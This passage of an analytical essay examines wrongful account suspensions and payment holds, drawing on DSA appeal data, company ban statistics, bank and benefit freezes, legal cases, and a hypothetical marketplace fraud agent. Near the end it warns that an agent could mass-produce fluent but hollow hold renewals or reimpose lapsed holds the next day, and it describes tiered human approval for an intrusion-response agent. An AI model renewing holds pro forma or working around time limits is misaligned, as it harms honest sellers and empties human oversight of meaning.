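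- **Article 23** deals with repeated misuse. Platforms must suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content, for a reasonable period and after a warning. They must also stop processing complaints from people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded ones, again after a warning.

The warning in Article 23 would help many honest users, but it applies to few suspensions. In the first half of 2025, 99% of platforms' moderation decisions were made to enforce the platforms' own terms, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). For those decisions, the Act requires platforms to give reasons and provide a complaints procedure, but not to warn users.

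Neither Article 20 nor Article 21 gives a complaint suspensive effect, so the account normally stays closed until someone decides.

### What the large totals count

Users have contested 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' internal procedures since the Digital Services Act took effect, according to the European Commission. Platforms reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million.

The 165 million decisions cover deleted posts and posts that platforms made harder to find, as well as accounts, so the overall rate doesn't mean that three in ten suspensions are wrong. If, say, 1 million of the decisions were suspensions, reversing all of them instead of none would change the overall rate by only 0.6 percentage points. The total also leaves out decisions that nobody contested.

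Reversal rates vary widely between companies. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* tabulates what the largest platforms reported for the second half of 2025, when they fully or partly reversed 39.1% of 45.3 million decisions. YouTube reversed 9.6%, TikTok 46.2%, Amazon 67.1% and the clothing marketplace SHEIN 93.5%. Google Search received another 17.8 million complaints but did not disclose how it decided them.

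The high rates at marketplaces are less encouraging for sellers than they look, because *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* links them to restored product listings, and a seller can get a listing back while the account remains on hold. The platform may also have been right to remove the listing, since a seller can win a complaint by supplying a certificate that was missing at the time.

The same reports show that platforms used Article 23 to suspend users 827,144 times for repeatedly posting illegal content, and Amazon accounted for 384,805 of those suspensions. Platforms also used it about 1.65 million times against people who filed unfounded complaints. YouTube accounted for 1.52 million of these cases and has the lowest reversal rate of the services above. It may receive unusually many hopeless complaints, or it may often reject good ones. If it often rejects good ones, it will also wrongly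 classify some users as abusers of the complaint system, and those users will lose their chance to prove it wrong.

### Decisions made without seeing the evidence

Figures specific to suspensions come from Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body certified under Article 21 that hears disputes about six social media services free of charge. Its *Transparency Report* covers April 2025 to March 2026, but the Centre only began taking suspension disputes in June 2025.

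| Stage | Account suspensions |
|---|---|
| Requests received | More than 14,000 |
| Within the Centre's scope | More than 5,000 |
| Decided after seeing the content | Fewer than 150 |
| Overturned | 35% of those, so about 50 at most |

The Centre asks the platform for the last post that led to the suspension, but the platform usually doesn't provide it. Some platforms say they can't find the post, even when the user has supplied all the agreed details. Others send something of little use, such as the user's profile description. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible suspension disputes.

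If the platform doesn't hand over the material within 30 days, the Centre may make a default decision in the user's favour. It did this in 7,378 of its roughly 10,300 decisions of all kinds, or 72%. A default decision is not evidence that the platform made a mistake, because nobody has compared the post with the rules.

Default decisions can badly distort the totals. The Centre decided for the user in about 88% of cases when these are counted, but in only 59% of the cases where it saw the content. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* reports that platforms lost 85.5% of the 7,770 disputes that outside bodies decided in the second half of 2025. It suggests that people may take only their strongest cases to these bodies, or that platforms may judge their own decisions too leniently. A large share of default decisions would be a simpler explanation.

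The 35% figure for suspensions avoids this problem, but it rests on only 150 of the 5,000 eligible disputes, or about 3%. Across all 5,000, the share of wrongful suspensions could be anywhere from about 1%, if the platforms were right in all the other cases, to about 98%, if they were wrong in all of them. The true share is presumably well inside that range, but the 150 cases can't narrow it much because they aren't a random sample. Platforms may find it easiest to supply a post when the violation is obvious, in which case 35% would be too low for the rest.

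The Centre also doesn't review some of the most serious mistakes. It doesn't accept disputes about hacked accounts, impersonation, copyright or child sexual abuse material, so someone suspended because a hacker posted abuse images from their account can't get a decision there.

The Centre took 65 days on average to issue a decision, and most decisions took between two weeks and three months. The average covers all kinds of disputes, so suspension cases may take more or less time. A seller losing 200 dollars a day would lose 13,000 dollars in 65 days, not counting any losses during the platform's own complaints procedure. The seller whose savings last 20 days would be bankrupt long before the decision.

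Winning a challenge doesn't guarantee that a user gets the account back. A TikTok user in Romania challenged a suspension for hate speech in March 2025. The Centre received the post in May, found that it broke no rule, and recommended restoring the post and removing the strike against the account. TikTok later confirmed that it did both. But platforms don't consistently tell the Centre what they do with its decisions, so there is no complete count of winners who got their accounts back.

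The Centre overturned platforms' decisions even more often when they had left content up. It reversed 63% of those decisions after seeing the content, including 36 of 45 about suspected scams. People chose which posts to dispute, so these figures don't measure how many scams platforms miss. They do show that a platform can be too harsh with some users while being too lenient with others.

### What companies report about bans

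Some AI companies also publish figures that separate account bans from other decisions. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). It received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, which is about 10.6% of appeals but less than 0.4% of bans.

Neither percentage is the rate of wrongful bans. The lower one would equal that rate only if everyone Anthropic wrongly banned had appealed and Anthropic had decided every appeal correctly. But there was only about one appeal for every 29 bans. Many of the accounts with no appeal probably belonged to spammers who opened new ones, though some may have belonged to honest people who did the same or gave up.

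The website No AI Lockout quotes Anthropic's figures for the previous six months as 1.45 million bans, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 bans overturned. The share of appeals that succeeded therefore rose from about 3% in that period to more than 10%. It is impossible to tell from these figures whether Anthropic made more mistakes or became better at correcting them.

Discord, a chat service, received appeals from 585,307 accounts in the year to March 2026 and removed at least one penalty from 10.37% of them, according to its own transparency report (Discord, 2026). These appeals cover warnings and temporary restrictions as well as permanent bans, and an account that wins one appeal may still be under another penalty. As Discord notes, a high overturn rate doesn't necessarily mean its enforcement is failing. A reviewer may remove a justified penalty to give someone a second chance.

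In an older six-month count that covers only Discord bans, 235,945 people appealed and 3,098 (1.3%) got their accounts back, according to PC Gamer's *Discord banned over 55 million accounts, 68 thousand servers in 6 months*. PC Gamer notes that Discord takes this to mean it is banning the right people. It could also mean that Discord's reviewers rarely change their minds.

| What users challenged | Number of challenges | Share decided for the user |
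|---|---|---|
| All moderation decisions in the EU, since the Act took effect | 165 million | 30% |
| All moderation decisions on the largest platforms, late 2025 | 45.3 million | 39.1% |
| Suspensions that an outside body could review | Fewer than 150 | 35% |
| Bans by Anthropic, early 2026 | 398,000 | 10.6% |
| All penalties on Discord, year to March 2026 | 585,307 accounts | 10.4% |
| Bans on Discord, older six-month period | 235,945 | 1.3% |

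The rates in the table range from 1.3% to 39.1%, but they don't rank the companies by accuracy, because each depends on which decisions it covers, who chose to appeal and how willing the reviewers were to admit a mistake. Anthropic's and Discord's totals also don't show how long people waited.

### Mistakes that came to light in 2026

Unlike totals, individual incidents can show how a reversal fails. Discord's software compares uploaded images with known harmful material and flags close matches for staff to review. Discord meant to pause the user's uploads during the review, but a bug caused the software to ban the account instead and stopped the ban from ending automatically, according to Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug* (2026).

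The Discord bug affected about 8,200 accounts from May 2026 and another 200 in one weekend in July. Dellinger (2026) reports in *Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images* that Discord suspended people over images including chessboards and Minecraft screenshots. One user said a Minecraft screenshot led Discord to permanently suspend them for child sexual abuse material.

Discord had designed this provisional action well, because it restricted only uploads and was supposed to end as soon as a person had looked at the image. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1585* (2026) reports that even accounts that reviewers had cleared stayed banned. Someone banned in May over a harmless picture could therefore have waited five weeks or more to get their account back. Discord has since apologised and says it has restored every affected account, though Windows Central points out that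 a user-added note on Discord's post disputes this.

A marketplace could catch a bug like this early by checking every day for sellers whom staff have cleared but who are still under a hold. It could then lift those mistaken holds without waiting for the sellers to appeal.

OpenAI corrected one mistake much faster, taking under three hours in June to restore users it had incorrectly suspended, according to a copy of its status page in Pulsetic's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026). But a quick repair like this can miss people whose cases differ from the rest. In *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, a post on OpenAI's forum, Madbaron (2026) complained of having appealed too early. Madbaron said that OpenAI automatically refused the appeal, then restored everyone who hadn't appealed, and that support staff said they couldn't reopen a final decision.

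A reply on the forum disputed this, saying that OpenAI had banned the account a day before the mass suspension and that specialists had reviewed it by hand. The ban may well have been justified, but the rule against reopening appeals is still a bad one for mistakes of this type. When a company discovers that its software has been flagging innocent people, it has new information about every appeal it refused while the fault was active.

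In November, users again reported a wave of ChatGPT bans. *ChatGPT突然大规模封号，包括付费用户* (2026), from the Chinese business news site 每经网, describes people who paid 200 dollars a month and lost access to their chats and work files without warning. OpenAI directed them to its appeal form but didn't publish how many accounts it had closed or why. It's impossible to tell from the complaints alone whether OpenAI made a large mistake or justifiably removed many abusive accounts.

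A developer posted on 28 November that Google had disabled his account while he was trying to complete an identity check for one of its AI coding tools. Millions of people saw the post, a Google DeepMind employee promised to help, and Google restored the account within a day (Sharma, 2026, *A Google account ban just went viral*). Google admitted that its systems for detecting hijacked accounts had flagged his by mistake, and said the ban had nothing to do with his use of AI. It also promised to let more people recover suspended accounts by text message.

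Getting an account back in a day is an excellent result, but it is weak evidence of how long other people wait. Sharma observes that most of them have only the appeal form.

At Meta, people complain mainly about who hears the appeal. Summarising a New York Times investigation, Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that Meta announced in March that AI would do more of the work of judging accounts and handling appeals. Meta later laid off thousands of staff, some of whom had done that work. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking for human review.

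One of the cases resembles the invented seller's. Camille Hanson and her husband ran an English-teaching business from Portugal, with nearly a million followers on Facebook and Instagram. Meta accused her of fraud and deception and marked the accounts for deletion. She appealed, and a week later Meta refused and told her she couldn't request another review. Portugal is in the EU, so if AI alone decided her appeal, it is hard to see how Meta complied with Article 20. Article 21 would also have allowed her to take the dispute outside Meta after the refusal.

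Athenia Rodney, who runs a Juneteenth organisation in New York, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers seized them. She sent identity documents, complained to a federal regulator and wrote to Meta's staff on LinkedIn, but nothing worked until the newspaper intervened.

Meta replied that its new AI tools make 13% fewer mistakes than its human staff and catch 10% more violations. It also said that older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper asked about, so these cases are poor evidence against the new ones. But the 13% figure is relative and doesn't show how many mistakes there are. If staff wrongly closed 100 accounts in every 10,000 decisions, the AI would wrongly close 87, or 174 if it made twice as many decisions. An AI that spots violations better than people do could also still be a poor judge of appeals against its own decisions.

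### A ban that came too late

In June 2026, the Oversight Board, an independent body that Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, ruled for the first time on the permanent closure of an account. The account holder, a man with more than 70,000 Instagram followers, had posted two images of a journalist with a bullseye over her face and a sexual insult about her.

The journalist complained to people she knew at Meta. According to the Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), staff removed only the insult after her first complaint. After the second, they found the two threats and closed the account permanently. By then the threats had been online for what the Board calls a prolonged period. She told the Board that the man had also stalked her offline, that his followers had threatened her too, and that she had to take security measures that restricted her work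 and private life.

The Board upheld the ban because it thought the threats were credible and nothing milder would have kept their target safe. But it criticised Meta for how it had treated both sides. It said that someone without friends at the company would have had no recourse, and that the account holder might have had more chances to understand what he had done wrong and to change if Meta had reacted earlier.

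Part of the problem was that Meta doesn't temporarily suspend Instagram accounts for breaking its rules, so it had no penalty between a mild one and a permanent ban. It had restricted this man ten times in the year before the ban, seven of them for 30 days, but had only stopped him from broadcasting live. He could still publish ordinary posts, which is where he made the threats. The Board suggested that a temporary suspension might sometimes be more proportionate than a ban, and that stopping someone from posting for a while would be more likely to change their behaviour.

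A short suspension also needs less evidence than a permanent ban, so staff could impose one sooner and investigate while it lasts. But a wider choice of penalties would have helped the journalist only if someone at Meta had looked at the posts, and for a long time nobody did.

The Board also received more than 750 public comments, mostly from people who had lost accounts. Many said that Meta had wrongly accused them of posting child sexual exploitation material. Others said that strangers had taken over their accounts, or that they couldn't appeal. The comments show what problems people report but not how common those problems are, because the commenters chose to write in and the Board did not investigate their cases. The ruling doesn't show how often Meta's bans are correct either, since Meta picked the case. Under its present rules, the Board can't take appeals from people who have lost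 their accounts.

### Why the true rate stays unknown

Reversal rates leave out innocent people who never appealed, so they can't show how many suspensions are wrongful. On the marketplace, this omission can make the same agent look either terrible or excellent.

Suppose the agent places 19,400 holds, 9,900 of them on honest sellers, and staff decide every appeal correctly. If 20% of the honest sellers and 5% of the fraudulent ones appeal, staff receive 2,455 appeals and reverse 1,980 holds, or 81% of those appealed. If instead honest sellers find the form confusing and only 5% appeal, while half of the fraudulent sellers do, staff receive 5,245 appeals and reverse 495 holds, or about 9%. In both cases, 51% of all the holds are wrongful.

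A marketplace that made appeals harder for honest people would report a lower reversal rate and could present it as a sign of accuracy. Making appeals easier might make a marketplace look more careless than before. Discord introduced in-app appeals at the end of 2025 and added staff to review them, so its figures from before and after that change may not be comparable.

The publicised cases are skewed the other way and probably make reversal look faster than it usually is. The developer whose account Google restored within a day had an enormous audience, Rodney had a newspaper's support, and the threatened journalist had friends at Meta.

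None of the figures above comes from a random sample, but a platform could use one to measure its own error rate. If the marketplace picked 400 of its holds at random and had independent reviewers investigate each, whether or not the seller had objected, it could estimate the share of wrongful holds to within about 5 percentage points. The reviewers would need access to the evidence, which Appeals Centre Europe lacked in most of its suspension disputes.

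The marketplace should also record how many days each wrongly suspended seller waits to withdraw money again. The published totals count a reversal after 10 days and one after 65 days as one successful appeal each, although the longer wait harms an honest seller far more.

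## How wide a hold should be and how long it may last

A long wait does less harm if the marketplace has stopped only part of the seller's business. Suppose the agent can hold just the payouts for orders that buyers have disputed and leave the rest of the account working. If the seller is a fraud, this partial hold prevents 500 of the 600 dollars that buyers would lose each day. If the seller is honest, it costs the seller 40 dollars a day instead of 200.

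### The proportionality test

Lawyers often choose between wider and narrower measures by asking whether a measure is proportionate. The usual test has three parts:

1. The measure must be suitable, meaning that it helps to achieve a legitimate aim.
2. It must be necessary, meaning that no less harmful measure would achieve the aim equally well.
3. It must be balanced, meaning that the harm it does is not excessive compared with the benefit.

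The European Court of Justice explained in *Commission and Others v Kadi* (2013) that, under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, a limit on a right must be proportionate and necessary and must respect the essence of the right. So even a very large benefit can't justify a limit that leaves nothing of the right.

Both the full hold and the partial hold are suitable because they reduce fraud. A payout hold would be unsuitable if the agent suspected the seller of posting abusive reviews of competitors, since it would leave the reviews up.

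Necessity is harder to judge. The partial hold does much less harm, but it still lets through 100 dollars of fraud a day, so it isn't equally effective. A strict reading of the test therefore allows the full hold. The same reasoning would allow the widest measure in most cases, because narrower ones usually let something through. Whether the marketplace should use the full hold then depends on balance.

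The partial hold is better than no hold if

p × 500 > (1 − p) × 40

where *p* is the chance that the seller is a fraud. This is true when *p* is above 40/540, or about 7%. Widening the partial hold to a full one prevents another 100 dollars of fraud a day and costs an honest seller another 160, so it is worthwhile only if

p × 100 > (1 − p) × 160

which is true when *p* is above 160/260, or about 62%. The table shows the expected loss per day to buyers and the seller together.

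| Chance of fraud | No hold | Partial hold | Full hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $30 | $43 | $190 |
| 10% | $60 | $46 | $180 |
| 40% | $240 | $64 | $120 |
| 70% | $420 | $82 | $60 |
| 90% | $540 | $94 | $20 |

The earlier 25% threshold came from comparing a full hold with no hold. If the agent can also place a partial hold, a seller at 40% suspicion should get that instead of a full hold, which cuts the expected loss by almost half.

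A gentler measure also leads to more holds. The agent flagged 10,000 of the million sellers on weak evidence, of whom 1,000 were frauds and 9,000 were honest. Full holds on this group would have done more harm than good. Partial holds for ten days would save buyers 5 million dollars and cost honest sellers 3.6 million. They pass the test, but 9,000 honest sellers who would otherwise have had no hold would lose 400 dollars each.

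The thresholds also depend on how fraudsters respond. If they learn that the marketplace holds only disputed payouts, they may promise slow delivery and withdraw the money before buyers complain. If the partial hold then prevented only 200 of the 600 dollars, the full hold would be better above about 29% suspicion instead of 62%. The marketplace would need to keep measuring how much fraud its partial holds stop.

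### One suspect deposit, every account

From at least 2011 until October 2016, the US bank Wells Fargo used full holds where partial ones would often have been enough. When it suspected that a customer had made a fraudulent deposit, it typically froze the whole account and any other accounts the customer had there. The bank relied largely on an automated system to pick out accounts for staff to review.

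The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) found this practice unfair. According to its *Consent Order* (2022), customers couldn't access any of their money for an average of at least two weeks, until the bank closed their accounts and returned the money. The bank agreed to pay more than 160 million dollars to over a million customers, or roughly 160 dollars each, without admitting or denying the findings. In its press release, the CFPB called the automated filter "faulty" and said the bank could have acted without harming customers.

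The order gives no figure for how many of the suspect deposits were fraudulent, so we can't tell from it how often the filter was wrong. But the freezes would have been too wide even if the filter had been quite accurate, because someone who had deposited a bad cheque, perhaps after being swindled, still needed the wages in the account to pay the rent.

The order required Wells Fargo to hold only the suspect deposit, or use another restraint short of a full freeze, when this was reasonable and "sufficient to prevent further fraud". The bank could still block all withdrawals when it had good reason to. The word "sufficient" raises the same difficulty as strict necessity, because a marketplace could argue that its partial hold is not sufficient if 100 dollars of fraud a day still gets through. The difficulty is smaller for a bank with one doubtful cheque, because holding the amount of the cheque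 usually covers everything the bank could lose on it.

The bank had begun to use narrower holds by the time of the order. Wells Fargo (2025) announced in January of that year that the order had terminated, and Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo Free of Consent Orders for First Time in 15 Years* (2026) reports that the bank has no public consent orders left. The order's rule on freezes therefore no longer binds the bank, but it is still a good model for a marketplace.

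### Suspending a whole group

A hold can also cover too many people. In December 2020, California's Employment Development Department, which pays unemployment benefits, hired a consultant to look for signs of fraud in nearly 10 million claims. The department stopped payments without warning on 1.1 million of them because of their fraud scores. Claimants then had to prove their identity through an online service, or the department would close their accounts permanently.

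At least 600,000 of the claims, about 55%, were legitimate, according to *The 2022-23 Budget*, an analysis by the Legislative Analyst's Office, the state legislature's nonpartisan fiscal adviser. The office notes that the true share may be higher because some honest claimants had little reason to verify their identity after their benefits had run out, and others may have given up in frustration. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2021) initially reported 1.4 million suspensions, but its later reports give 1.1 million.

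The department had reason to worry about fraud. The state administration later estimated that fraudsters might have taken 20 billion dollars during the pandemic, nearly all of it from a temporary federal programme for self-employed people. Claimants in that programme had no employer to confirm their work and could at first collect several months of back payments at once.

But the department could have asked for the same proof of identity before it stopped the payments. The Legislative Analyst's Office later said the department could have given people 30 days' notice. Instead, legitimate claimants went several weeks without payments while they re-established their claims. Notice would have let fraudsters collect for another month, and with perhaps half a million fraudulent claims, that could have been expensive. To limit the cost, the department could have suspended the highest-scoring claims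 immediately and written to everyone else before suspending theirs.

The UK tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), made a similar mistake with child benefit in 2025. Parents who move abroad usually lose the benefit, but many don't tell HMRC they have left. HMRC compared its records with Home Office travel data, suspended payments to people who seemed to have left, and wrote to ask them for evidence that they still lived in the UK.

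The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) explains why the data were unreliable. The data recorded planned journeys, so someone who cancelled a trip at the last minute could appear to have left. They covered only flights, so a family that flew out and came home by ferry could appear never to have returned, as could people in Northern Ireland who came back through Ireland and across the land border.

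HMRC knew about some of these weaknesses. In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff first checked payroll records and removed anyone who still seemed to have a job in the UK. HMRC then suspended 3,656 claims and found 61% of the claimants ineligible. When it expanded the scheme in August 2025, it had only temporary staff available, decided the payroll check was too complicated for them, and moved the check to the end of the process. By October it had suspended 23,794 claims.

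By 27 July, HMRC had found about 14,400 claimants eligible and 9,300 ineligible, with about 100 cases still open, according to a letter to Parliament from its chief executive (Marks, 2026). So roughly six in ten of the suspensions were mistaken. In Northern Ireland, 744 of 826 suspensions were mistaken, or 90%. Earlier counts had differed because of recording errors, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026). The latest count may slightly overstate how many claimants were eligible, because HMRC began to let people confirm their eligibility by phone without sending documents.

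HMRC brought back a simpler version of the payroll check in the autumn, and that check cleared 5,327 people. If HMRC had excluded them before suspending anyone, the share of suspended claimants who were ineligible would have been about 49% instead of 38%, based on the figures the National Audit Office had in April.

HMRC also had little to gain from suspending people before it wrote to them. A family with two children receives about 45 pounds a week, or 195 pounds a month. At that rate, paying all 9,300 ineligible claimants for another month would have cost about 1.8 million pounds, which HMRC could have tried to recover, compared with the 60 million pounds it estimates the exercise saved. Each month of suspension withheld about 2.8 million pounds from eligible families.

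According to an internal report described in The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted*, HMRC also suspended payments first because it expected this to have the effect of "prompting customers to contact us". It probably did, since people notice missing money more quickly than they answer a letter. But if the aim is to get a reply, it is enough to send a letter first and suspend payments only for those who don't answer.

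HMRC adopted that order when it restarted the scheme in March 2026. Claimants now have at least a month to send evidence before HMRC suspends anything, and another month before it makes a final decision. HMRC also checks payroll records first, uses ferry and rail data, and asks for two kinds of evidence instead of four. According to Marks, HMRC had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries by 27 July and closed about 650, of which almost half involved ineligible claimants. That share may change, because most cases were still open.

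| | Holds | Known to be mistaken | How long people waited | A narrower option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wells Fargo | Over 1 million customers | Not published | At least two weeks on average | Hold only the suspect deposit |
| California | 1.1 million claims | At least 600,000 | Several weeks | Give 30 days' notice |
| HMRC | About 23,800 claims | About 14,400 | Average unknown | Check payroll records, then write first |

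HMRC backdated the payments of everyone it cleared, but by April it had paid only £3,200 in compensation, to 51 people. It couldn't tell the National Audit Office how long it took on average to restart payments. Without that figure, HMRC can't measure how much harm families suffered while their payments were suspended.

### When a temporary measure stops being temporary

In October 2001, a United Nations committee listed Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi national, as an associate of Osama bin Laden, al-Qaeda or the Taliban. The EU then froze all his funds as a precaution against terrorism. No court had convicted him of anything, and the freeze had no end date.

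Nearly ten years after the EU froze Yassin Abdullah Kadi's funds, the General Court of the European Union ruled in his favour. It found that the freeze unjustifiably restricted his right to property because of how much it covered and how long it had lasted (*The General Court annuls the regulation freezing Yassin Abdullah Kadi's funds*, 2010). He had also never seen the evidence against him, so he couldn't answer it properly.

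The court also questioned whether the freeze was still temporary, remarking that ten years is a substantial period "in the scale of a human life" (quoted in van Ginkel, 2011, *Kadi-Judgement Revisited*). The judges left open whether the measure was now preventative or punitive, but they treated its long duration as a reason to examine the case more strictly.

The European Commission, the Council of the EU and the UK appealed. They argued that a freeze, unlike a punishment, aims to prevent future threats rather than respond to something a person has been proved to have done. They added that the freeze was meant to be temporary and allowed exceptions. Kadi replied that such a wide measure had become punitive by lasting so long.

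The governments were right about the purpose of a freeze, but it is hard to judge from that purpose how much harm a freeze does. A year-long hold costs an honest seller 73,000 dollars, the same as closing the account would.

A provisional measure can also become final much sooner. For the seller whose savings last 20 days, a full hold has a permanent effect from day 20, even if the marketplace intends to lift it on day 30. Wells Fargo went straight from freezing accounts to closing them, so customers got their money back but not their accounts.

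Kadi's victory didn't release his money immediately, because the ruling could take effect only after any appeal. The Court of Justice dismissed the appeals in July 2013, as New Law Journal's *European Commission and another v Kadi* (2013) reports. By then the UN had taken him off its list, according to the Charity & Security Network.

### Four days for a payment, 18 months for a doctor

A fixed time limit can stop a hold from continuing in this way. UK banks must normally deliver a payment by the end of the next business day. Since 30 October 2024, they have been able to delay a payment if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone other than the payer. Regulation Tomorrow's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) explains that the bank must establish those grounds by the end of the next business day, and can delay the payment only if it needs more time to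 ask the customer or someone else about it.

A bank may delay a payment only as long as necessary, and never more than four business days after receiving the order. For a payment ordered on Monday, the bank must have its grounds for the delay by the end of Tuesday and decide by the end of Friday. According to FIN's *Payment Delay Regulations to take effect on 30 October* (2024), the bank may use the time only to decide whether to make the payment. The rules also cover how it must tell the payer about the delay.

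Four days is reasonable here because the question is narrow and the payer, who is the likely victim, usually wants to help answer it. The bank can ask whether they really know the person they are paying. The hold is also partial by design, because it delays only one payment.

The marketplace's question is harder to settle because the seller, who knows the answer, may be the fraudster. With a four-day limit on full holds, an honest seller would lose at most 800 dollars. But if staff still needed ten days to review the case, a fraudulent seller could trade for the last six and would take 3,600 dollars from buyers.

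Investigations of doctors can take far longer, so the UK's Medical Act 1983 lets a tribunal suspend a doctor or restrict their work for up to 18 months while the regulator, the General Medical Council, investigates. The tribunal must review the order within six months and regularly after that. If the regulator needs more than 18 months, it must ask a court, which can add up to 12 months at a time.

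In *General Medical Council v Hiew* (2007), the Court of Appeal held that the regulator must show why an extension is justified. The judge can consider the seriousness of the allegations, the evidence for them, the risk to patients, the harm to the doctor and the reason the case is unfinished. That reason is especially useful to consider because a long delay may be the regulator's fault.

Eighteen months is still a long time to go without work. The limit makes sense only because the tribunal can impose conditions instead of suspension, such as supervision or a ban on certain procedures, and can change the order at each review. A marketplace that copied the 18-month limit without the reviews would adopt the long suspension without a safeguard that helps justify it.

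### Should a hold lapse or last?

Someone has to decide what happens if nobody acts before the time limit. The hold can lapse unless the marketplace renews it, or it can stay until somebody lifts it.

When Kadi's case began, the UN committee could remove a name from its sanctions list only if every member agreed. From 2011, if an independent ombudsperson recommended removal, the name came off 60 days after the committee had considered the recommendation, unless every member agreed to keep it. One country could no longer block such a removal just by withholding its consent. But as Kadi pointed out to the European Court of Justice, any member could still refer the case to the Security Council, where the permanent members have vetoes.

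The main argument for letting holds lapse is that it shifts the burden of delay onto the marketplace. A hold that stays until lifted already protects the marketplace from fraud, so the agent and the staff may see no downside to keeping it. If the hold will lapse, the marketplace has to finish the review first or risk paying refunds.

The case for letting holds last is that a backlog shouldn't release fraudsters. Suppose the agent has placed full holds on 100 sellers at 40% suspicion. On day 10, staff still haven't finished reviewing 20 of them, of whom 8 are frauds and 12 are honest, and they need another 20 days. The marketplace has three choices:

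- If the holds stay, the honest sellers lose another 48,000 dollars.
- If the holds lapse, buyers lose 96,000 dollars.
- If the full holds shrink to partial ones, buyers lose 16,000 dollars and honest sellers 9,600, or 25,600 in total.

Keeping the holds is better than letting them lapse if nothing else changes. But if the threat of a lapse made the marketplace hire enough reviewers to cut the backlog from 20 sellers to 5, buyers would lose only 24,000 dollars. If the longer holds put two of the 12 honest sellers out of business, at 40,000 dollars each, the total cost of keeping the holds would rise to 128,000 dollars.

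Shrinking the hold avoids most of the harm on both sides and doesn't require guessing how the marketplace will respond. It seems the best default for most sellers whose reviews run late. The partial hold also needs an end date, because at 40 dollars a day it would cost an honest seller 14,600 dollars in a year.

### Waiting out the clock

Any hold that ends automatically at a deadline gives a guilty person a reason to stall. The child benefit cases suggest how serious this could be. By the end of December 2025, HMRC had finished 93% of the cases where it eventually found the claimant eligible, but only 10% of those where it found the claimant ineligible. If every remaining suspension had lapsed then, payments would have restarted for about 1,000 eligible claimants and 8,100 ineligible ones.

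The main reason is probably that eligible people reply. Civil Service World's *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error* reports that the claimants in the 5,600 cases then still open hadn't answered HMRC's letters or calls. HMRC had also given everyone an extra four weeks to respond, which kept the cases without a reply open longer. The difference would be smaller on a marketplace, where a fraudster who wants to keep trading has a strong incentive to answer.

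One solution is to pause the time limit while the marketplace is waiting for the seller. If staff ask for invoices on day 2 and the seller sends them on day 8, those six days don't count towards the limit. The marketplace should ask for everything it needs in one list, so that it can't keep extending the hold with new questions. The time limit should resume only when the seller has answered the whole list, so that a fraudster can't use up the time by sending one useless document at a time.

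Stopping the clock is unfair if the marketplace itself caused the silence. During the pandemic, California's unemployment department disqualified 3.4 million claims because it had not received or processed documents in time. Its offices each had an estimated 450 pounds of unopened mail, and fewer than 1% of callers reached anyone. About 200,000 claimants appealed, and 78% of them won, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office. People who appeal are more likely than others to have a good case, but many of them had plainly lost their benefits because the department couldn't keep up with its mail.

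Before a marketplace pauses the time limit on a hold, it should therefore confirm that its message reached the seller and that no reply is waiting in a queue. It should also accept late replies. HMRC's total of ineligible claimants fell from 9,600 in February to 9,300 in July, as people who had asked it to reconsider sent more evidence.

### Renewal as a formality

Requiring a hold to be renewed gives little protection if every renewal succeeds. Kadi's case shows how this can happen even after a court has intervened. In September 2008, the Court of Justice annulled the first freeze but left it in force for three months so that the EU could correct its mistakes. The Commission sent Kadi a summary of the reasons for listing him and invited his comments. He sent evidence in his defence and asked to see the evidence against him. On 28 November, the Commission adopted a new regulation that kept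 his funds frozen. It replied to him only after that, and refused to show him the evidence.

Kadi had received reasons and a chance to reply, but the General Court of the European Union found that the Commission had respected his rights "only in the most formal and superficial sense". The Commission had made no real effort to answer his evidence, even on the few points where the allegations were precise enough for him to dispute them.

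An AI agent could make this problem much worse. A person who has to write out reasons for renewing a hold may notice that there aren't any, but an agent can write 10,000 renewals in a few minutes, each with a fluent explanation based on the original suspicion. The marketplace should therefore require each renewal to cite something learned since the last decision, not just the fraud score again, or to explain what information it is still waiting for and why that hasn't arrived.

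The same rule should apply to a new hold on a seller whose previous hold has just ended. Otherwise the agent could let a hold lapse on day 10 and place another on day 11 for the same reasons.

A marketplace can also compare its renewal rate with how often its holds are mistaken. In the earlier example, 51 of every 100 holds were on honest sellers. If the marketplace renewed 95 of those 100 holds, at least 46 of the renewals would be on honest sellers, because only 49 of the sellers were frauds. The reviews would be releasing at most 5 of the 51 honest sellers, however carefully the agent had written its reasons.

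## Who may impose a hold, and who may halt an agent

Besides setting rules for the width, length and renewal of holds, the marketplace has to decide who may place them. It could let the agent place holds by itself or make it wait for a member of staff. Staff also need the power to stop the agent when it goes wrong, though stopping it can do harm too.

### Reversible steps without a person

A common design lets an agent act alone if it can undo the step and makes it wait for a person if it can't. In SENTINEL-RL, their system for catching network intruders, Vallabhaneni and colleagues describe three tiers of action:

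- The agent may read logs and gather other information at any time.
- It may take reversible steps, such as quarantining an inbox or cutting a live session, once a second AI agent has checked the reasoning.
- It may not take irreversible steps, such as disconnecting a machine from the network, until a person clicks to approve.

Other passages in the paper require a person to approve any change to the network, which would rule out the second tier. The published tests don't show which rule applies in practice, because they measured detection and speed without cutting off any real users.

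The agent must also write a script to reverse each action it proposes, and staff can run that script with one click. The system first tries each containment step on a simulated copy of the network, to avoid mistakes such as quarantining the only server that translates internet names into addresses. Both safeguards are sensible ways to protect the network, but neither measures what a person loses by being cut off.

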